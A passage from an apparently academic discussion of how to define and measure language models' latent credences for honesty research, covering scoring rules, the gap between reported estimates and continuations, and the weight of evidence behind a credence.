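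"Latent credence" is as good as "latent belief" for the hidden right answer and the sincere error, and more precise. Credences also have the advantage that researchers know how to reward accurate reports of them. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain and reports r, a penalty based on squared error will on average be

$$0.7\,(1 - r)^2 + 0.3\,r^2,$$

which is smallest when r is 0.7. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting its actual credence. Friedl and colleagues nevertheless define honesty in terms of a single best guess, partly because language models in conversation usually make plain statements instead of listing probabilities. For such statements, "belief" is the more natural word.

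It is also not always clear which number is the model's credence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes the estimate a model reports from the state reflected in how it continues a text and later revises its estimate. In smaller models, telling the model a rate affected only the estimate it reported, while showing it a record of outcomes affected only how it continued the text. The reported estimates and the continuations agreed more closely in larger models. The probability a small model reports may therefore be a poor guide to the credence it acts on.

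The case with no view is hard for "credence" even when the number is clear. Imagine a coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and a bent coin that nobody has tossed. Someone might give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. Now both coins land heads ten times in a row. A simple rule estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2):

| Coin | Estimate before | Estimate after ten heads |
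|---|---|---|
| 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | 501/1,002 = 0.50 | 511/1,012 ≈ 0.505 |
| Never tossed | 1/2 = 0.50 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 |

The same credence can thus reflect a great deal of evidence or none. *Same Answer, Different Future* separates the content of a language model's belief from the weight of the evidence behind it. If a researcher reports only that a model has a "latent credence of 0.5" about the stars, readers can't tell whether the model has weighed evidence or has none. If it has none, it would be more accurate to report that the model has no view, and to use none of the four terms.
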